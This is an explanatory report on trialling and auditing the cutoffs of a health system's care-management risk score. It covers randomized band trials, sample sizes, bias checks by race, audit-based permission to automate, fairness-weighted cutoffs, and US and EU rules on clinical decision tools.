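This equals 4 when nobody is randomized and 1.7 when half are. But costs curve steeply upwards near the top of a risk ranking, so straight lines fitted to the whole population would be misleading. A health system should base its conclusion on the patients it randomizes.

For an upper cutoff at the 97th percentile, the trial could work as follows:

1. The health system chooses a band from the 95th to the 99th percentile. Patients above it still receive automatic offers, and patients between the lower cutoff and the band still go to their physician.
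2. When a patient first enters the band, a computer assigns them at random to an automatic offer or a physician's review. The patient keeps that assignment for a year, even if the score changes.
3. Both groups receive the same letters, calls and programme, so the only difference is whether a physician decides who gets an offer.
4. The health system reserves places for each group. Otherwise automatic enrolments could fill the programme and leave no room for patients whom physicians refer, which would exaggerate the difference.
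5. After a year, analysts compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they enrolled.

The main outcome could be the share of patients with an unplanned hospital admission, measured from claims so that it includes those who never joined. The health system should also record deaths, emergency visits, measures of health such as blood pressure, and the cost of places and physicians' time. In Kaiser's trial, case managers could override the assignments, which moved patients between the groups and made an effect harder to detect. Staff should still be able to override assignments for safety, but they should record each override and the reason.

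A trial needs fewer patients if it randomizes individuals rather than whole clinics, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. The veterans' trial planned for 352 patients per centre and a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of patients at the same centre. In a simple trial randomized by centre, those figures would multiply the number of patients needed by 1 + 351 × 0.01, or about 4.5. But if individuals are randomized, physicians will see some of their patients enrolled automatically and may review the others differently.

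### How many patients the trial needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of patients who have the outcome. With Camden's 400 patients per group and a readmission rate of 62%, the formula gives a detectable difference of 9.7 points, close to the 9.6 that Finkelstein and colleagues calculated.

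The difference between the groups in a band trial will be small, because many patients won't take part and some would enrol under either route. The next table assumes that 40% of patients in the band would go into hospital within a year, and that taking part lowers that risk by 10 percentage points. Both figures are invented, and the reduction is optimistic.

| Take part after automatic offer | Take part after physician's review | Difference in admissions | Patients needed per group |
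|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 20% | 0.6 points | 107,000 |
| 26% | 3% | 2.3 points | 7,300 |
| 70% | 20% | 5.0 points | 1,500 |

A health system with 100,000 patients has 4,000 in the band, or 2,000 per group. It could run the trial alone only if most patients accepted automatic offers. Under the assumptions in the table's middle row, a system would need about 365,000 patients to run the trial alone, so several systems of this size would have to pool their results. Widening the band would also add patients, but many of them would be far from the cutoff being tested. If physicians are good at choosing people who benefit, the difference in admissions will be smaller than the table shows and the trial will have to be larger.

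Automatic enrolment can clearly reduce admissions and still cost more than it saves. In the last row, automatic offers bring in 50 more participants per 100 patients. At $1,000 per place, that costs $50,000, or $45,000 after subtracting the $5,000 saved on reviews. If an admission costs $20,000, automatic enrolment has to prevent 2.25 more admissions per 100 patients to break even.

With 2,000 patients per group and an observed difference of 5.0 points, the confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 8.0. The health system could conclude that automatic enrolment prevents admissions, but not that it pays for itself, because the interval includes differences below the break-even value of 2.25. It needs about 5,100 patients per group for an 80% chance of showing that enrolment pays for itself. The health system should lower the upper cutoff if the whole interval lies above 2.25, and raise it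 if the whole interval lies below. The true difference at a perfectly placed cutoff is 2.25, so a narrow interval that includes 2.25 may mean that the cutoff is already about right.

The same trial is impractical at the 55th percentile. Suppose 12% of patients there are hospitalised within a year, 3% of those reviewed join the programme, and joining reduces their risk by 5 percentage points. Review would then lower the hospitalisation rate by 0.15 points, and detecting that would take about 750,000 patients per group. A health system could instead give physicians a random mix of patients from just above and just below the lower cutoff, without showing which side each patient is on. If physicians refer almost nobody from either side, the cutoff is probably too low. If they refer many from both sides, and care managers find needs they can meet, patients below the cutoff are going without useful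 help.

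## Auditing the tiers after launch

A trial tests a cutoff once, under one year's conditions. Afterwards, data feeds break, physicians join and leave, and the level of need at a given percentile changes. Four routine checks can reveal these problems. Three use records the health system already keeps, and the fourth, a chart review, requires new work.

| Check | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|
| Health of patients at each cutoff, by group | A label that underrates one group's needs |
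| Referral rate and yield, by physician | Physicians who refer too many, too few or the wrong patients |
| Share of the automatic tier found ineligible or unsuitable | Stale or faulty data, or an upper cutoff that is too low |
| Random chart review below the lower cutoff | Needs that the model missed |

### Whether equal scores mean equal health

For the first check, an analyst takes the patients within one percentile of each cutoff and compares their health by group, using a measure such as the number of active chronic conditions. Comparing predicted with actual cost is not enough, because the biased score in the 2019 study passed that test.

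In a population of 100,000, 2,000 patients fall in the band from the 96th to the 98th percentile. Suppose an eighth of them are Black, the rest are White, and the number of conditions per patient has a standard deviation of 2.5 (both figures are invented). The analyst can then measure the gap between the groups to within about a third of a condition either way, and so could easily detect the 2019 gap of a full condition at the 97th percentile. For smaller groups, the analyst has to widen the band or combine several years.

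The health measure should date from before enrolment, so that any benefit from the programme doesn't look like an error in the score.

The same kind of comparison has exposed faults in other scores. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a federal evidence review, describes three studies of severity scores proposed for rationing care in a crisis. Black patients died less often than White patients with the same predicted risk. A hospital that used these scores to prioritise the patients most likely to survive would therefore have ranked Black patients too low.

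### Referral rate and yield

A physician's yield is the share of referred patients for whom the care manager finds a need the programme can meet. The next table places the invented reviewers from the cutoff calculations in a referral tier where 20% of patients would benefit, and assumes that care managers always recognise those patients.

| Physician | Referral rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good reviewer | 40% | 40% |
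| Weak reviewer | 42% | 24% |
| Rarely refers | 4% | 56% |
| Refers everyone | 100% | 20% |

The health system needs both the referral rate and the yield. The good and weak reviewers refer almost the same share of patients, so the referral rate alone doesn't distinguish them. The physician who rarely refers has the best yield but misses 90% of the patients who would benefit.

Yields are also noisy. With 840 patients to review, the physician who rarely refers makes about 30 referrals, so a measured yield of 56% is compatible with a true yield of 38% to 74%. Comparisons should use patients with similar scores. A low referral rate may be reasonable where the practice already offers much of what the programme does.

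### Who turns out not to belong in the automatic tier

Staff who remove a patient from the automatic tier should record why. Some patients are ineligible because they have moved or changed insurer. Others are eligible but unsuitable, for example because they are close to death or because a transplant clinic already coordinates their care. For a third group, the care manager finds nothing to do.

A high share of ineligible patients can be normal, as it was in the insurer's trial and the food programme. A sudden change in that share is more informative. If 250 patients enter the tier each month and 30% are usually ineligible, the monthly share will vary by chance between about 24% and 36% in most months. A month at 45% suggests a problem with the data.

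Faults that lower scores are harder to see here. Missing records can lower scores, as happened with the child welfare scores in Allegheny County. When they make sick patients look healthy, those patients drop out of the tier and healthier ones take their places, so care managers more often find nothing to do for the patients in it.

The health system should judge the upper cutoff only by the patients just above it. With the good reviewer, automatic enrolment is the best choice if at least half of those patients would benefit. The share who would benefit could be 65% across the whole tier but only 40% between the 97th and 98th percentiles, in which case the cutoff is too low even though the tier's average is above half.

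### Why referral records distort the picture

Care managers' records from the referral tier give a biased measure of the model's errors, because they cover only patients whom the model placed between the cutoffs and a physician then chose to refer. With the good reviewer, 40% of referred patients would benefit, compared with 20% of all patients in the tier. This gap widens as physicians get better at identifying the patients who would benefit.

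With the earlier values, enrolment without review breaks even when 25% of patients would benefit. An analyst who took the 40% at face value would expect automatic enrolment of the whole tier to gain $600 per patient, but it would actually lose $200 per patient.

To avoid this, the health system can have care managers assess a random sample of the patients physicians turned down. That gives the true share who would benefit, and with it the physicians' accuracy:

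s = referral rate × yield / share who would benefit

For the good reviewer this is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.20, or 0.80. But even a perfect sample of the referral tier contains nobody below the lower cutoff, so if the model's worst errors put sick patients there, the referral records will make the model look better than it is.

### A random sample below the lower cutoff

Of 100,000 patients, 55,000 are below the 55th percentile. If 1% of them merit enrolment, the design misses 550 people. That is a large number for a programme with about 1,300 places. The chance that n random chart reviews find at least one such patient is

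1 − (1 − share who merit enrolment)ⁿ

If the true share of missed patients is 1%, the probability of finding at least one in 300 reviews is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Finding none therefore suggests that the true share is below roughly 1%, which could still mean more than 500 missed patients. To lower that limit to 0.2%, or 110 patients, the health system would need about 1,500 reviews without a single case. At ten minutes each, 300 reviews take 50 hours and 1,500 take 250.

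A single case among 300 is hard to interpret. The best estimate would be about 180 missed patients, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 1,000.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every patient who merits enrolment. If they recognise only 70%, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 88%. Charts are least informative for people who rarely see a doctor, and the model may also underrate these people most, so reviewers should phone some patients as well. Mixing in charts from the referral tier prevents reviewers from assuming that every patient is healthy.

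A simple random sample also gives little information about minorities. If a group makes up 12% of patients, 300 reviews include about 36 of its members, and finding no case among them rules out only rates above about 8%. The health system should draw a separate sample of 300 from each group it is worried about. Miss rates can differ widely between groups. In a study that Tipton and colleagues describe, a program that searched records for opioid misuse missed 32% of Black patients and 17% of White patients who were misusing opioids.

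### Letting the permission to automate expire

How often should a health system repeat these samples? Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, gives a rule for a similar problem. Fraud departments approve payments with low scores automatically, block those with high scores and send the rest to an analyst. Deng proposes that a band of scores should stay automated only while recent random audits support it:

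upper bound on error rate + (largest assumed rise per period × average age of audits) ≤ limit

The upper bound comes from a random sample of payments in the band that staff checked. The second term makes old audits count for less. When the sum exceeds the limit, the whole band goes back to analysts. Deng proves that past audits and current scores alone can't guarantee anything about today's error rate, so some assumption about change is unavoidable.

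In one example from online shopping data, auditors found 85 frauds among 6,643 payments in the lowest band, or 1.3%. The upper bound was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the band passed, but only on the assumption that fraud had not increased since the audits, which were 15 days old on average. The band would have failed if the fraud rate could have been rising by more than 0.006 percentage points a day.

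Deng tested the procedure on three public datasets. With no allowance for change, it automated between 67% and 84% of cases. With an allowance of 2.5% of the limit per period, automation fell to 5% in two datasets and 60% in the third. In the shopping data, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% cut the share of payments that staff had to review from 27.0% to 23.2%, but raising it to 30% increased that share to 37.6%. Too few audits leave bands without permission to automate, while too many use up the time that automation saves.

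The audits and the delays before their results arrived were simulated, with no real analysts. In a further test on synthetic data, an allowance that Deng predicted would stop all automation left 99% of cases automated. The procedure also needed slightly to moderately more review than a simpler one based on recent audits. Deng attributes the extra review to the allowance for old evidence, but that allowance was zero in the comparison.

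The principle carries over to care management better than the numbers do. Automatic enrolment and the exclusion of patients below the lower cutoff are both automated decisions, so both should depend on recent random audits. The exclusion needs far more evidence because its error rate has to be very low. If the limit is 1% and the audits are fresh, 299 reviews that find no missed patients are enough. If the audits are six months old and the share of missed patients could be rising by 0.1 percentage points a month, the health system needs about 750 such reviews, and by ten months no number is enough because the possible rise alone reaches the limit.

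The automatic tier can tolerate more errors, so a small sample may be enough. If 35 of 100 randomly chosen patients just above the upper cutoff would not benefit, the upper bound on that share is about 44%, which is below the 50% that the good reviewer's cutoff allows.

A fraud department eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, whereas a health system has only a reviewer's opinion about whether a patient would benefit. Falling back on manual review is also harder. Physicians could review the 3,000 patients in the automatic tier in about 150 hours, at three minutes each, but they could not review another 55,000. If the exclusion fails its audit, the health system will have to change the label or find the missed patients another way, such as by inviting referrals of people who are not on any list.

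### Moving a cutoff to narrow a gap between groups

When an audit finds that one group is sicker at the same score, moving the cutoff is a tempting repair. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, tested a way to do this when places are limited. Their method uses one cutoff for everyone and chooses the value that minimises

loss = α × missed cases + β × false alarms + γ × gap between groups

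The first two terms are rates, and the gap is the difference between groups in the share of true cases found. The weights α, β and γ express how much each problem matters. If the resulting cutoff selects more people than there are places, the method raises the cutoff until the number selected fits.

The researchers tested this on public data about income, reoffending and diabetes, with places for 25% of people. In 80.8% of 9,000 runs, the number of places alone determined the cutoff, so changing γ made no difference. This follows from the design, because a single ranking with a fixed number of places always selects the same people. The percentage depends on the weights, many of which favoured helping almost everyone. The percentage rose to 98.7% with places for 10% of people, and care management programmes usually have places for even fewer.

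γ did matter in the reoffending data, where raising it from 0.5 to 3 reduced the gap from 0.195 to 0.164 but also reduced the share of cases found from 0.325 to 0.262. With a single cutoff, finding fewer cases means selecting fewer people, so the method narrowed the gap by leaving places empty.

Separate cutoffs for each group would move places between groups instead of leaving them empty. Singh and colleagues reject such cutoffs because US law restricts them in hiring and lending. Those laws don't cover care management, but setting cutoffs by race would carry a legal risk there too. Patients within each group would also still be ranked by cost. Changing the label, as in the 2019 retraining, is the better fix because it needs only one cutoff and no information about race.

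The federal review gives some support for changing the score. Tipton and colleagues found 44 studies of ways to reduce bias and sorted them into eight approaches, including replacing the predicted outcome. The most direct evidence from practice comes from organ transplants. Before US hospitals adopted a new score for allocating lungs, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. The gap almost disappeared, though other changes over the same period may have contributed.

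Lowering a cutoff did less in lung cancer screening. One study in the review compared minimum predicted risks of 1.5% and 1%, and a smaller share of Black and Hispanic people than of White people qualified under either cutoff. Its researchers suggested adding risk factors to the model. Of the review's 17 studies on how algorithms affect disparities, only the 2019 study covered care management, so nobody has yet shown that a new label improves the health of the patients it moves up.

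### What the law requires

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the main US rule in the Federal Register (2024) under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (February 2026 text) forbids health systems to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through such tools. Health systems must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these traits and, according to the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*, to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

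The rule very probably covers offers of extra care. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* quotes HHS as listing "risk prediction" and "allocation of resources" among the covered uses. If a patient complains, HHS will ask whether the health system made reasonable efforts, and audit records are good evidence that it did. But a health system that checks only the inputs can miss label-choice bias. The 2019 algorithm used age and sex, which would bring it under the duty, but not race.

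Recent changes have weakened federal protection against this kind of bias. A neutral rule has a disparate impact if it burdens one group more than others. National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department stopped treating disparate impact as discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law for programmes with federal funding. The department also repealed a provision that let funding recipients take affirmative action to overcome such effects. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that HHS has since issued a final rule ending its use of disparate impact to determine discrimination. Section 1557 is a separate law that draws on Title VI, and it is unclear how far the change narrows the rule on decision support tools.

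US transparency rules apply to developers rather than health systems. Companies seeking certification for their health record software must disclose how its predictive tools were developed and tested, a disclosure that the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* compares to a nutrition label. This covers a care management score supplied as part of certified software, but a score bought separately from an analytics company may fall outside it. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that a final rule published on October 28, 2026 will remove the requirement on December 28. After that, buyers who want to know a score's label and test results will need to demand them in the contract.

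In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An offer of enrolment that a patient can decline probably doesn't have such effects. Excluding a patient who scores below the lower cutoff, without anyone reviewing the case, is more likely to, because the patient may miss care they need. The referral tier falls outside Article 22 as long as the physician really makes the decision.

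The EU's AI Act also classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess eligibility for essential public services, including health care. That could cover enrolment in a publicly funded programme. The Act will require high-risk systems to have human overseers who understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias and can override its output. These duties do not apply yet. When they do, review by a physician who has 840 names and no time to open the records will be poor evidence of oversight.
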